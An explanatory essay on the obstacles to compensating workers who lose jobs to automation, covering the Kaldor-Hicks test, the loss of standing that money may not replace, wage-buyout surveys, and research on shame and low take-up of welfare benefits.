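# Obstacles to compensating workers who lose jobs to automation

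## The idea of paying the losers out of the gains

Displacement is the loss of a job to a machine or program. The employer usually saves money, and the worker usually loses income, at least for a time. Compensation is a payment to make up for that loss, unlike poverty relief, which governments give to people because they are poor, whatever the cause. When the employer saves more than the worker loses, the savings could in principle repay the worker in full with money left over. Economists formalized this idea in the 1930s, but employers and governments have seldom acted on it.

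### A thousand workers and a cheap machine

A commenter in an online discussion of automation gave an example in round numbers. A thousand people each earn $20,000 a year doing a horrible job. Then a machine becomes available that costs almost nothing to buy and can do one person's work for $1,000 a year. Replacing all thousand people cuts the yearly cost from $20 million to $1 million, which leaves a gain of $19 million a year for somebody.

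The workers might keep the gain from automation. Each would stop working and still receive $19,000 a year, while the employer would spend the same amount as before. The commenter counted these workers as better off, since they would give up $1,000 and escape a job they hated, but added that of course this would never happen.

Alternatively, the owners might keep the gains. Each worker's pay then falls from $20,000 a year to nothing, and they may or may not find another job, while the business gains $19,000 a year for each worker it lets go. The commenter thought this was the most likely result. In the short run, meaning a few decades, the harm to the workers could well exceed the benefit to the owners.

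The last possibility is a split. A union negotiates a special deal, or a government worried about unemployment and discontent intervenes, and the workers end up somewhere between $0 and $19,000. Administrative costs use up part of the gain.

The share that workers need depends on how much they dislike their jobs. Suppose a worker who earns $20,000 a year has no other job to go to, but would give up $5,000 a year to be rid of this one. Paying that worker $15,000 a year to stay at home would leave them exactly as well off as before. The employer can pay up to $19,000 without losing anything, so the two sides have $4,000 to divide. A scheme that costs more than $4,000 per worker to run would use up all of it. A worker who would give up only $500 to escape the job needs $19,500, which is more than the employer saves.

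Suppose a machine that costs *m* a year replaces a worker who earns *w* a year. Let *v* be the yearly value to the worker of the freed time, whether spent in another job or at rest. The worker loses *w* − *v* and the employer gains *w* − *m*, so the gain exceeds the loss only if *v* is greater than *m*, whatever the wage. But the employer profits from installing the machine whenever *m* is less than *w*. So if the machine costs less than the wage but more than the freed time is worth to the worker, the employer's profit is too small to cover the worker's loss.

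### Where the gain goes when prices fall

Another participant in the discussion objected that the example left out the price of the product. If the thousand people made widgets, the price of widgets in a competitive market would fall considerably, and everyone who buys them would benefit. The objector argued that this could easily be the most important effect of all, and that owners would be very unlikely to keep everything, even in the short run, unless they had something like a monopoly. The first commenter had allowed for some of this in a parenthesis, adding that lower prices might lead to new jobs in the long run.

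The English economist David Ricardo described this mechanism two centuries ago in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. In his account, the first manufacturer to use a machine makes great profits for a time. As rivals adopt the machine, competition pushes the price down to the cost of production. The manufacturer then earns the same profit as before and benefits from the improvement only as a customer.

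If competition runs its full course in the widget trade, the $19 million a year ends up with the buyers. The total gain has probably grown a little, because people buy more widgets at the lower price. But the employer's profits are back where they started, so compensation would have to come from the buyers. If there are a million of them, each is better off by about $19 a year, including the displaced worker if he buys widgets. The objection is right about where the money goes, but the worker who lost $20,000 has still not been repaid. Repaying him would need a tax, or something like one, on a very large number of people who have each gained a little and may not have noticed.

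### A test that asks only whether repayment is possible

Economists compare outcomes like these by two standards. A Pareto improvement, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off. In the example, the change is a Pareto improvement if workers draw $19,000 for doing nothing and each of them prefers this to the old job, but not if owners keep the saving.

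The Kaldor-Hicks test is much easier to pass. A change passes if the winners could repay the losers and still gain. Feldman stresses in his dictionary entry, *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, that the repayment need not actually happen, which is why some economists speak of a "potential Pareto improvement". He measures a winner's gain as the largest sum that person could give up after the change and still be as well off as before, and a loser's loss as the smallest payment that would restore the old position, like the $15,000 above.

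The machine passes the test if each of the thousand workers values the freed time at more than $1,000 a year. It passes whether the workers retire on $19,000 or get nothing, because the winners could have paid them in either case. The test has technical problems (a change and its reversal can both pass), but the economists who devised it intended it to ignore whether the losers are actually paid. They wanted a standard that left the division of the gains to somebody else.

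### From Decker to Hicks

Proposals to pay the losers are older than the test. In *Serious considerations on the several high duties* (1743), Sir Matthew Decker, a Dutch-born London merchant who had governed the East India Company, argued for raising all public revenue through a single tax. He wanted to abolish customs duties, and *Religion, Colonising and Trade* quotes his plan to "make all our ports free". He proposed to continue the salaries of those whom free trade would hurt. This was compensation in the full sense, since people would actually receive money for a particular loss.

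Ricardo took up the question of losers from machinery in a chapter he added to his *Principles* in 1821. He opened it by withdrawing his earlier opinion that machinery benefited every class, including workers. He had reasoned that if a new machine quadrupled the output of stockings and demand only doubled, some stocking-makers would lose their jobs, but the owners of the capital that had paid them would use it to hire people to make something else. He had expected wages to hold up and goods to become cheaper.

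A worked example changed Ricardo's mind. A capitalist has £20,000, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 for wages. Each year his workers produce food and necessaries worth £15,000, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves him £2,000 in profit to live on. One year he has half the workers build a machine, and he ends the year with a machine worth £7,500 and £7,500 of food and necessaries. After he takes his usual £2,000, his capital is as large as before, but only £5,500 of it is available for the next year's wages, so well over half of the workers lose their jobs. From then on the business produces £7,500 a year, half as much as before, while the capitalist's income stays the same.

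Ricardo concluded that the workers' belief that machinery often hurt them was "not founded on prejudice and error". An owner will install a machine if it raises profit, even when total output falls. The displaced workers then have no other jobs to go to, their labour is worth little to them, and there may be no surplus to repay their losses. Ricardo did not think this was the usual outcome. He wrote that machines arrive gradually and that cheaper goods let capitalists save more and in time hire more. He also opposed discouraging machinery, because he thought capital would go abroad and take the demand for labour with it. The chapter contains no plan for paying the workers in the meantime.

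The modern test came out of a dispute about whether economists could recommend policies. Lionel Robbins had argued that no scientific method allows an economist to weigh one person's satisfaction against another's. Almost every policy hurts somebody, so this seemed to rule out nearly all advice. The encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics* recounts how, in 1938, Roy Harrod discussed the 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, Britain's duties on imported grain. Repeal harmed landowners and helped people who ate bread. Harrod argued that economists could call it a gain for the whole community only if they treated everyone affected as in some sense equal. Nicholas Kaldor replied in 1939 that the comparison was unnecessary. Economists need only show that the rest of the community would still be better off after compensating every loser in full. In a passage the article quotes, he called whether the landlords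 should actually be compensated "a political question".

Later that year John Hicks (1939) built a general theory on Kaldor's reply in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*. He observed that under private enterprise any ordinary change of policy moves prices, which always damages people on one side of the market. He therefore counted a reform as an improvement if the losers could be compensated and a net advantage would still remain. He knew that losers had mostly not been compensated, and wrote that "economic progress has accumulated a roll of victims". He also did not think that they always should be. He considered this a question of distribution, on which he expected no generally acceptable principle.

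In a footnote, Hicks discussed what he called the hard-boiled attitude, that losers deserve nothing because they should have allowed for the risk. For inventions and other ordinary changes that raise productivity, he judged this "probably a decisive consideration". So one of the two men the test is named after thought the case for actually paying losers was weak in exactly the thousand workers' situation. But he warned that economists who always took this line would weaken the case for pursuing efficiency in other ways. He advised considering every reform together with some compensation, and subtracting any output lost because of the compensation, for instance through the taxes that pay for it.

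That advice has had less influence than the test. An analyst can report that a change passes the test without anyone having to pay the losers. Glick and Lozada, economists at the University of Utah, object to this use of the test in a 2025 working paper on free trade. They note that Hicks later retracted some of his claims, and they want economists to identify how a change affects each group and leave judgements about welfare and distribution to political debate. Their criticism concerns what economists infer from possible repayment, and it leaves open whether actual repayment would be a good idea.

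### Compensation and other payments

Displaced workers can receive several other payments that people often confuse with compensation. The payments differ in whether they come before or after the loss, what conditions they carry, and why they are made.

| Payment | Before or after the loss? | On what condition? | For what reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | After | The person suffered a loss from a particular cause | To make good that loss |
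| Unemployment benefit | After | The person has no job and, in most systems, is looking for one | To support people between jobs |
| Basic income | Both, at regular intervals | None, beyond living in the place that pays it | To give everyone a minimum income |
| Insurance | After, though the premiums come before | The person has cover and the event has happened | The insurer promised to pay in return for premiums |
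| Wage buyout | The offer comes before | The worker agrees to give up the job | To buy something the worker holds |

The widget workers would get unemployment benefit on the same terms as people whose factory burned down, and it would stop when they found work, even if the new job paid half as much as the old one. Compensation would cover the missing half. A basic income would go to the widget workers, the owner who replaced them and the customers. It may leave the workers better off than a badly run compensation scheme would, but the amount doesn't depend on what they lost.

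Insurance works only if someone sees the danger and pays premiums while the job still exists. Hicks assumed that people could do something like this when he referred to risks they ought to have allowed for. A wage buyout is the only one of these payments that lets the worker refuse. A worker who needs $15,000 and one who needs $19,500 can each turn down an offer that is too low, while an official who works out compensation after the job is lost has to guess those figures.

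Actual programmes do not always fit one row. Many governments, for example, run unemployment benefit as insurance with compulsory contributions. The clearest American attempt to compensate workers according to the cause of their job loss again concerned trade. Aho and Bayard recount in *Costs and Benefits of Trade Adjustment Assistance* that the head of the steelworkers' union put the idea on the national agenda in 1954, and that Congress adopted it in 1962 as part of a package to win labour's support for a round of tariff negotiations. The programme offered money and adjustment services to workers who could attribute their layoff to a tariff cut in their industry. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) draws lessons from that experience for helping workers who lose jobs to artificial intelligence.

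### What stands in the way

Automation may produce gains large enough to repay the workers who lose their jobs, but several obstacles make repayment difficult. A job gives a person standing as well as wages, and money does not replace that standing. Some people who qualify for a payment are ashamed to claim it. Both givers and receivers may see the money as a handout, unearned and not owed, even when it is meant to repair a loss. Those who gain from automation have reasons to keep their gains, and they can easily break a promise to share them later. It is also hard to establish that a given wave of automation produced a net gain that could fund compensation. Some of the income that winners report may come from extraction, which takes from others without adding to output. Workers who ask for compensation also have to show that a machine took their job, when the cause might have been a recession,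 a foreign competitor or a bad manager.

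## The loss of standing that money does not replace

Suppose a widget maker replaces a worker with a machine but keeps paying her full wage of $20,000 a year for doing nothing. She loses no income, but she does lose the benefits of working itself, such as a routine, companionship and a purpose for the day. She may also lose standing, which is the regard that she and other people have for her as somebody who earns a living.

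A person can lose the benefits of working, such as routine and company, without losing standing, and the reverse. A lottery winner who stays at home gives up both, but few people think less of him. A woman who volunteers in a charity shop has both, though her neighbours may still think of her as out of work. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) quotes a woman who lost her factory job in the Austrian town of Marienthal during the depression of the 1930s. She wanted to go back, not only for the money but because "stuck here alone between one's own four walls, one isn't really alive". She was describing a loss of company and activity more than a loss of standing.

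A worker who earns *w* and values the freed time at *v* loses *w* − *v*. Here *v* = *f* − *b* − *s*, where *f* is the yearly value of the free time itself, *s* is the value of the standing that comes with the job, and *b* is the value of the other benefits of working. The payment that leaves the worker as well off as before is therefore *w* − *f* + *b* + *s*, and full pay is enough only if *f* is at least as large as *b* + *s*. The widget worker who needed $15,000 a year to stay at home might value free time at $8,000, routine and company at $1,000, and standing at $2,000. If she instead valued standing at $9,000, she would need $22,000, which is more than her wage and more than the employer saves.

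Korinek and Juelfs (2022) prove in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* that the payment that makes a worker indifferent between working and not working is always below the wage if the job offers nothing good besides pay. If the job offers other benefits, the payment can exceed the wage. There may even be no sufficient payment, because some workers may value the job so highly that no amount of extra consumption would make up for losing it. Korinek and Juelfs think most workers are cheaper to compensate than this, and cite a Gallup finding that about 65% of American employees are not engaged in their work. But employees who are not engaged in their work may still care a great deal about having a job.

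### Shame, guilt and sadness

A worker who loses her job to a machine has usually done nothing wrong and has no reason to feel guilty, but she can still feel ashamed if she believes that people her age ought to have a job. Shame is the painful sense of being a lesser person, in one's own eyes or in the eyes of others. Guilt concerns something one did, and a guilty person can apologise or repair the damage. Sadness at a loss involves no judgement of oneself, so a worker can miss her workmates and think as well of herself as ever.

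The distinction matters because different things relieve these feelings. Finding new company should ease a person's sadness over the company she lost, while her shame should ease when the norm changes or stops applying to her, even if she spends her days as before.

Unemployed people's survey answers seem to reflect a judgement about their lives more than constant low mood. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2011) describes earlier research in which long-term unemployed people rated their satisfaction with life much lower than employed people did, but felt about as good over a whole day. They were sadder than employed people while doing similar things, but spent more of the day on things they enjoyed. *A Note on Unhappiness and Unemployment Duration* (Clark, 2006) found little evidence in three large European surveys from the 1990s that people get used to being out of work.

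### Joblessness among other jobless people

If unemployment hurts because it breaks a social norm, it should hurt less where many people are unemployed. The economist Andrew Clark tested this in *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (2003), using a British survey that interviewed the same people every year and asked about symptoms of mental distress. People with jobs generally had lower well-being when unemployment in their region was higher, but unemployed men had higher well-being. Unemployed men also did better if someone else in their household was out of work. Clark suggested that a weakening norm might help explain why high unemployment persists.

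Clark, Knabe and Rätzel (2008), in *Unemployment as a Social Norm in Germany*, repeated the test with surveys from 1984 to 2006, using about 60,000 answers from each sex. People rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. On the trend line for men, the gap in satisfaction between the employed and the unemployed was about 1.8 points where unemployment was 5%, and 1.3 points where it was 20%. The German states varied widely around that line. When Clark and colleagues followed the same men over time and allowed for income and family circumstances, they also found that regional unemployment hurt jobless men less than employed men, though in one of their two estimates the difference was significant only at the 10% level. They found no such effect for women.

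The gap could also shrink because people with jobs become more afraid of losing them, and the German figures do not rule this out. The British result is harder to explain that way, since unemployed men there did better in absolute terms, but they may just have had more company. Clark and colleagues also mention an older finding that unemployed people think less of themselves when they have no outside cause to blame. A machine that replaces a thousand people at once is a very visible outside cause, so those workers may feel less shame than someone dismissed alone.

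### When the unemployed retire

An unemployed person who retires still has no job and usually has a similar income, but nobody expects a pensioner to work. Hetschko and colleagues (2014) used German surveys from 1984 to 2009 to follow people into retirement. In the working paper version of their study, the average life satisfaction of 696 people who retired after long-term unemployment rose from 6.12 to 6.47 on a scale from 0 to 10. It stayed at about 7.2 among the roughly 2,100 people who retired from a job. According to a press summary on Marginal Revolution's *What happens when the unemployed retire?* (2014), the gain for the unemployed was about twice the increase in happiness that newlyweds experience.

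Men who retired from unemployment gained 0.3 to 0.4 points more than men who retired from a job, even after the researchers allowed for changes in health and income, as well as job search and family circumstances. Changes in health and income therefore do not explain most of the gain. For women the difference was close to zero, unless they had also been unemployed earlier in life.

In the working paper, Hetschko and colleagues attributed the lasting harm of unemployment solely to the norm to work, because retirement restores neither routine nor workmates. On a poster about the 2014 article, they wrote more cautiously that loss of identity explains the harm "at least to some extent". The caution seems right, because retirement also ends dealings with the employment office and replaces an uncertain income with a secure one.

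People who were unemployed before retiring remained less satisfied than other pensioners, but not necessarily because of lingering shame. The researchers could observe 258 of them before they lost their jobs. While these people were still working, their average satisfaction was already only 6.31, compared with about 7.3 for those who kept their jobs until retirement. It was 6.61 after they retired.

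A comparison of 45 countries counts against the idea that pensioners escape the norm to work. Howley and Knight report that Stam and colleagues (2018) measured the norm directly, from people's answers about work ethic. A strong norm reduced the well-being of retirees and of disabled men without jobs, relative to employed people, but not that of the unemployed. However, countries differ in many other ways, and Hetschko and colleagues had the advantage of following the same people from unemployment into retirement.

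### Paid work and equal cash

Hussam and colleagues ran an experiment to separate a job's income from everything else it provides. They studied 745 Rohingya adults who had fled Myanmar to refugee camps in Bangladesh and could not legally take formal jobs. They randomly assigned them, by neighbourhood block, to a work group, a cash group or a control group. For eight weeks, the work group earned an average of 450 taka (about $5.30) a week for recording what their neighbours were doing, four times a day on about three days a week. The cash group received the same amount for answering a five-minute weekly survey, and the control group received 50 taka for the survey.

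The researchers combined depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth and similar measures into one index of well-being. Compared with the control group, the index rose by 0.21 in the work group. It rose by 0.06 in the cash group, too small a change to distinguish from no effect. At the end, the researchers unexpectedly offered the workers one more week of work. About 70% were willing to do it for nothing, and 55% preferred unpaid work to receiving 200 taka for a short survey, although 200 taka was about as much as the average participant had in savings.

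Company and routine seem to explain little of this. The workers had only slightly more conversations than the cash group, and a calendar that fixed some workers' schedules in advance made no difference. Self-worth changed more. When asked to rank their own value to their families, men ranked themselves higher if they had the job and lower if they received only the cash, while women ranked themselves higher in both cases. The men who received only cash ranked themselves lower even though Hussam and colleagues had presented it as earnings from the survey to make it feel less like a gift.

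These refugees gained a light, part-time job, whereas a displaced worker loses an established one. Six weeks after the jobs ended, the refugees who had worked were no worse off than the control group and were still better off on some measures. But they had known from the start that the work would end, and most people around them were jobless too.

### Offers to pay people for stopping work

To cut nitrogen pollution, the Dutch government offered in 2022 to buy out dairy farmers for more than the full value of their farms. Nationwide protests followed. "I don't want a bag of money from the government," said one protester, a vet who depended on the dairy trade. Yet in an earlier poll, 40% of Dutch farmers had said they would give up their business for the right compensation.

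*On Paying Workers to Stop Working* (Pelc, 2025) reports three surveys about wage buyouts, with over 7,500 American adults in all. In January 2022, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc asked about 2,450 employed people how willing they would be to stop working at their current job for the foreseeable future in exchange for a monthly cheque equal to their full salary. Among those not told who would pay, 69% leaned towards accepting and a quarter leaned against. Just under 32% were fully willing, and a little over 8% were not willing at all.

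Pelc told other respondents, chosen at random, who would send the cheque. Their average willingness was 7.07 out of 10 if it came from the former employer and 6.39 if it came from the government. This difference was as large as that between respondents in the political centre and those at the far end of the scale. If a job were only a source of income, it should not matter who paid, unless people trusted one payer more to keep paying.

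The second survey, of 2,092 people, described a government programme that would continue their salary and health insurance. Respondents who would have to stop working to qualify rated the offer at 6.86 on average, while those who would have to halve their hours rated it at 8.17. Pelc writes that a majority would choose the shorter hours, but each person rated only one version, so the figures show only a higher average rating. The difference is still large, and hard to explain if work is only a burden. People who work half-time gain free time and keep a job, with most of the company and standing that go with it. They also keep their skills in case the programme ends.

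In the third survey, in May 2023, Pelc asked 3,145 people whether they would stop working if a lottery prize replaced their income for life, and whether they would if a government programme paid the same amount. Republicans were more reluctant than others to join the programme, but no more reluctant to stop working after winning the lottery. They seem to have objected more to the government's role than to not working. Protestants were more reluctant in both cases.

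Workers in routine occupations, which are easier to automate, were more willing to accept a buyout, as were people who thought a machine was likely to take their job. Miners were the most willing of any industry group, and men were no more reluctant than women, which contradicts the common view that male industrial workers are uniquely attached to their jobs. People who placed themselves higher on a ladder of social status were less willing, perhaps because they had more standing to lose.

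Pelc found that workers in occupations exposed to automation identified less with their jobs. He leaves open whether they detached themselves from work they expected to lose or never felt much attachment to it. Workers who expect to lose their jobs soon also have a simpler reason to accept compensation, because they compare it with being dismissed without it, not with keeping the job. They may gladly take the money and still end up worse off than if their jobs had not been automated.

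### Whether any payment could be enough

The argument that money cannot compensate a displaced worker has four premises:

1. A job gives a worker standing as well as income.
2. The standing depends on a norm that people of working age should work, so the worker loses standing along with the job.
3. A payment for not working replaces the income but not the standing.
4. No amount of income can make up for the lost standing.

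If all four premises are true, no payment fully compensates the worker. The German and Bangladeshi findings support the claims about standing and the norm fairly well, though more clearly for men than for women. The premise about payments for not working is too broad, because a pension is such a payment and unemployed Germans became more satisfied when they started to draw one. How much standing a payment preserves seems to depend on what people call it and who pays it.

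The last premise is the weakest. *Non-Fungible Costs*, an online essay, defends something close to it with the example of a couple who move from the city to a larger home in the suburbs. Both think the move was right, but one still misses the city because more space does not replace restaurants and friends. The essay argues that a net increase in well-paid jobs likewise does not restore the livelihoods and dignity of people who lost theirs. A commenter objected that a couple who still endorse the move must have weighed the loss against the gain. The author replied that accepting a trade-off does not make one thing a substitute for the other.

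The loss of standing does remain after compensation. But compensation only has to leave the worker as well off overall, and the gains from leaving a job can outweigh a loss that money does not replace. Most of Pelc's respondents leaned towards giving up their jobs if they kept exactly their old pay, so for them the free time apparently outweighed everything the job provided besides pay. The last premise is therefore false as a claim about all workers.

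Money may be unable to replace lost standing for some of the quarter who leaned against Pelc's offer of full pay. He never offered more than that, so his figures cannot separate people who would have accepted a higher offer from people who would have refused any amount. The first group can be compensated, but this costs more than their wage, and the savings from a machine will seldom cover it.

The majority's answer also does not prove that full pay would have made up for losing their jobs. They were imagining an offer they could refuse, while a displaced worker learns that her employer no longer needs her. Korinek and Juelfs warn that workers may happily accept a payout and then suffer from losing benefits of work they had overlooked, such as structure and social contact. None of these researchers followed displaced workers who continued to receive their full wage, which would test the question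 directly.

### Other ways to supply what work provides

Korinek and Juelfs accept that jobs provide more than income, but they conjecture that in the long run society could provide the other benefits more efficiently by other means. They imagine a future in which machines do almost everything for less than it costs to keep a human alive. They would then give everyone a basic income, and people who enjoyed working could continue for its own sake.

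Korinek and Juelfs model their proposal on retirement. People of working age dread unemployment, yet retirement makes people happier on average. Korinek and Juelfs attribute this partly to the belief that retirees have earned their rest and partly to the customs and institutions around retirement. They propose telling a similar story about humanity as a whole, that it has finished its economic task and can stop working. New institutions would provide companionship, structure and meaning. The two expect that this may take a generation, and would consider supporting jobs in the meantime for people who want them.

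Company and structure are probably easier to replace than standing, because clubs, classes and voluntary work already provide them, while standing depends on what other people believe. In the future that Korinek and Juelfs describe, hardly anyone would need a job, so being without one would not set anyone apart. Today's displaced workers, however, live among people who still go to work. If Clark is right about the norm, unemployment hurts most when few others are out of work, which is also when a special programme for the displaced would be cheapest.

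Shorter hours would avoid some of this problem, because nobody would have to lose their job. If the widget work can be divided, machines could do half of each person's job for $500 a year. The employer could then pay every worker $19,500 for half the hours and spend no more than before, but it would give up the $19 million a year it could save by dismissing them all.

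## Shame at claiming a transfer

Displaced workers who would accept compensation still have to claim it. Nearly 100 million Americans receive government help with needs such as food, housing and health care. But *Stigma and the Social Safety Net* (Lasky-Fink, Linos and Wallace, 2026) notes that as many as half of the people who qualify for such programmes do not take part. Shame is one possible reason.

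### Shame as a cost of claiming

In 1983 the economist Robert Moffitt modeled why some poor American families did not claim the cash welfare they qualified for. In his model, claiming brings a fixed amount of stigma. If *p* is the payment and *c* is the sum that would make up for the stigma, a family claims only when *p* is greater than *c*, and is then better off by *p* − *c*.

Suppose three widget workers lose their jobs to machines, and each can claim $6,000 a year. The shame of claiming is as bad as losing $1,000 for Ann, $4,000 for Bill and $9,000 for Carol. Ann claims and is $5,000 better off, Bill claims and is $2,000 better off, and Carol does not claim. Take-up is two-thirds, and the government spends $12,000 to make the workers $7,000 better off.

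The government can get Carol to claim by raising the payment above $9,000, but then it also pays more to Ann and Bill, who were already claiming. Or it can make claiming less shameful. If Carol's shame falls from $9,000 to $5,500, she claims the original $6,000.

Workers lose standing when they lose their jobs, and the shame of claiming adds to that loss. Carol loses the standing whether or not she claims. If Ann, Bill and Carol have each lost $6,000 a year in all, full compensation must cover both that loss and the shame of claiming, which makes it $7,000 for Ann, $10,000 for Bill and $15,000 for Carol. An official cannot tell which of them needs which amount.

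If the shame of claiming is fixed regardless of the payment's size, it should deter few people from claiming a large sum. Somebody who is too embarrassed to claim $500 may well claim $15,000, which is closer to what a lost job is worth. Moffitt also allowed for shame that grows with the payment, but found evidence mainly of the fixed kind.

### What a claim suggests to other people

Moffitt took the shame as given. Besley and Coate (1992), in *Understanding welfare stigma*, offered two explanations of where it comes from.

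One explanation for the shame is that claiming a benefit can signal unwillingness to work. Neighbours cannot directly observe whether someone is willing to work, so they judge a claimant by what they believe about claimants in general. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 adults in a town dislike work and live on benefits, and another 50 claim because of bad luck. A neighbour who knows nothing else about a person would put the chance that he is work-shy at 5%, but would raise it to 50% on learning that he claims. This judgment hurts unlucky claimants as much as the others. If a machine then displaces 400 more workers and they all claim, only 50 of the 500 claimants are work-shy, so the neighbour would put the chance at 10%. If everyone received a dividend, neighbours could infer nothing from the fact that a person received it.

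The other explanation is resentment. Taxpayers fund the benefits and dislike supporting people they think could support themselves. Claimants know this, which makes claiming unpleasant. Mass displacement would weaken the signal, but it would also raise the tax bill, which would increase resentment unless taxpayers believed that the new claimants had no choice.

### A norm that weakens as more people claim

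*Social Norms and Economic Incentives in the Welfare State* (Lindbeck, Nyberg and Weibull, 1999) presents a model in which everyone chooses between working and living on a transfer, and votes on the size of the transfer. It assumes a social norm that people should live off their own work, which each person feels more strongly the more people follow it. An earlier working paper by the same economists, *Social Norms, the Welfare State, and Voting* (1996), shows that such a norm can produce more than one stable outcome.

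For example, a town of 1,000 adults might have a transfer that anyone without a job can claim. Apart from shame, 100 people would be $12,000 a year better off claiming it than working, 600 would be $6,000 better off, and 300 would be worse off. The shame of claiming is as bad as losing $10,000 a year when hardly anyone claims, and this amount falls by $1,000 for every 100 people who do.

1. If only the 100 with most to gain are claiming, shame costs $9,000. That is less than their $12,000 gain, so they carry on. It is more than the $6,000 that the 600 would gain, so the 600 keep working. Nobody wants to change, and the outcome is stable.
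2. If the 600 are claiming too, there are 700 claimants and shame costs only $3,000. The 600 gain $6,000, so they carry on as well. This outcome is also stable.
3. At 400 claimants, shame costs exactly $6,000. With fewer than that, people among the 600 who are claiming go back to work. With more, those who are still working give up their jobs and claim.

The same town, with the same wages and the same transfer, can therefore settle with either 10% or 70% of its adults on benefits.

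Now suppose a machine displaces 200 of the 600 workers, who can find no other work and have to claim the transfer. There are then 300 claimants, shame costs $7,000, and the other 400 workers keep their jobs. The displaced 200 take new jobs when they appear. If the machine displaces 350 workers instead, there are 450 claimants and shame costs only $5,500. The remaining 250 workers now prefer the transfer and leave their jobs, so all 700 people are claiming and none of them wants the new jobs when they appear.

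Lindbeck, Nyberg and Weibull (2003), in *Social Norms and Welfare State Dynamics*, found that a temporary rise in unemployment can leave a lasting rise in the number of people on benefits if the norm against living on them takes time to adjust. They also found that voters choose less generous benefits when the norm weakens in this way. The norm could take a generation to adjust. Lindbeck and Nyberg, in *Raising Children to Work Hard*, argue that generous social insurance gives parents less reason to teach their children to feel bad about living on benefits.

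Widespread displacement would thus make it easier for displaced workers to claim the transfer, and might make the transfer much more expensive. The expensive outcome depends on two assumptions. First, many people must be nearly indifferent between work and the transfer, as the 600 are. If their gains were more spread out, the town might have only one stable outcome. Second, people who leave their jobs by choice must be able to claim the transfer. If only workers displaced by a machine could claim it, the 250 who quit would receive nothing. If the displaced workers could also keep it after finding new work, they would have no reason to refuse new jobs.

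### Ignorance, paperwork and small sums

Low take-up by itself is poor evidence of shame, because people also fail to claim when they have never heard of a programme, think they do not qualify, dislike the forms, or expect too little money to bother. *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits* (Bhargava and Manoli, 2015) collects estimates of take-up in the United States from the mid-2000s. Take-up was 42% for cash assistance to poor families with children, 55% for food stamps, and 75% for the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up the pay of low earners. Cash assistance is the most embarrassing of the three, but it also takes much more work to claim than the tax credit, which only requires filling in a line on a tax return.

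People with children claimed the tax credit more often than people without (81% against 56%), and they can also get far more from it. In 2009 a worker without children could receive at most $457, while some families could get over $5,600. If the shame of claiming is the same however large the payment, more people will put up with it for a larger one, which would produce this pattern. The fixed effort of filling in a form would produce it too, and people are also more likely to have heard about a large payment.

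Economists who followed Moffitt tended to explain what they could of low take-up and attribute the rest to stigma. This is risky because the rest includes the effects of everything they failed to measure. A better test for stigma is to keep the payment and the procedure the same and change only the words that describe them.

### Letters that differ only in wording

In November 2010, Bhargava and Manoli worked with the American tax agency to write to 35,050 Californians who appeared to qualify for the tax credit. These people had filed tax returns without claiming it and had ignored one reminder. To claim, they only had to sign a short form and post it back in a stamped envelope. The average credit paid was about $500. The researchers randomly chose which version of the letter each person received.

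Of the people sent a simplified letter and form, 23% claimed, compared with 14% of those sent a denser letter and a longer form, much like the ones they had already ignored. A headline giving the maximum credit raised the rate from 23% to 31%. Among people with children, the simpler letter helped those with below-average incomes more than twice as much as the others.

Two versions of the letter were meant to reduce shame. One presented the credit as a reward for work, with the headline "You may have earned a refund due to your many hours of employment". Slightly fewer people claimed than with the ordinary simplified letter. That difference could easily be chance, but the margin of error makes a gain of much more than one percentage point unlikely. The other version mentioned that four out of five people usually claim their refund, and it reduced claims by 4 percentage points.

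The most likely explanation is that the people who received the letters felt little shame to begin with. People claim this credit privately, by post, and only those who have worked can get it. When Bhargava and Manoli asked an online sample whether they respected anyone who claimed it, the average answer was 77 on a scale from 0 to 100, and fewer than 4% disagreed. The researchers could only guess why the message about other people backfired, but in their survey it seemed to make people somewhat more likely to expect an audit.

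Lasky-Fink and Linos, in *Improving delivery of the social safety net*, tested letters about emergency rental aid in American cities during the Covid-19 pandemic. Renters who received plain information requested applications 52% more often than renters who received nothing. Wording designed to reduce shame raised requests by about 18% over plain information, and its effect may have been larger for renters of colour.

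*It's Not Your Fault*, a 2022 working paper whose title suggests the message it tested, covered two field experiments with 117,073 people in all. According to Harvard Kennedy School, the wording raised finished applications by about 11%, less than it raised requests. Some of the people it encouraged presumably gave up on the forms. In two online experiments, the same wording made people feel less ashamed of themselves without changing what they thought of the programme, which suggests that it worked by reducing shame rather than by making the aid look more valuable.

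Wording can also affect people who have already accepted the money. Thomas, Otis and colleagues (2020), in *Toward a science of delivering aid with dignity*, gave cash to 565 residents of poor settlements in Nairobi, Kenya. They told some that the money was to relieve poverty, some that it would help them pursue their own goals, and some that it would help them support their families and community. The recipients then chose between business-skills videos and entertainment videos. Only the community message both reduced the stigma recipients felt and led significantly more of them to choose the business videos.

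Everyone in this experiment received the cash, so it does not show whether the message would raise take-up. Donors were just as willing to give when they saw the message that worked best for recipients, so a more dignified message need not drive supporters away. Kenyans who predicted which message would work best in their own community ranked the messages more accurately than the researchers' pilot studies did.

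### People who hide the benefits they receive

*Stigma in Welfare Programs* (Celhay, Meyer and Mittag, 2025) looks for evidence of shame among people who receive a benefit but conceal it from survey interviewers. These people have already heard of the benefit and completed the paperwork, so neither ignorance nor paperwork can explain why they conceal it. The study compares the answers that New York households gave in two government surveys with official records of payments from 2007 to 2012. In the larger survey, 25% of households that had received food stamps did not report them, and 59% of those that had received cash welfare did not report it. Very few households reported benefits they had not received.

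Many of these people had probably forgotten, or were confused about which programme had paid them. Celhay and colleagues therefore checked whether recipients were more open about claiming where more of their neighbours claimed, as the model of Lindbeck and colleagues implies. Where the share of households on food stamps was 10 percentage points higher, the share of recipients who failed to report them was 0.9 points lower, after allowing for income and many other differences. For cash welfare, it was 3.2 points lower.

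For food stamps, the pattern appeared when an interviewer asked the questions in person or by telephone, but not when people answered by post, as one would expect if embarrassment were the cause. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers could not choose who answered by post, and the people who did were somewhat better off. The researchers found no similar pattern in refusals to answer a question about earnings, so areas with many claimants do not seem to be simply more cooperative with surveys.

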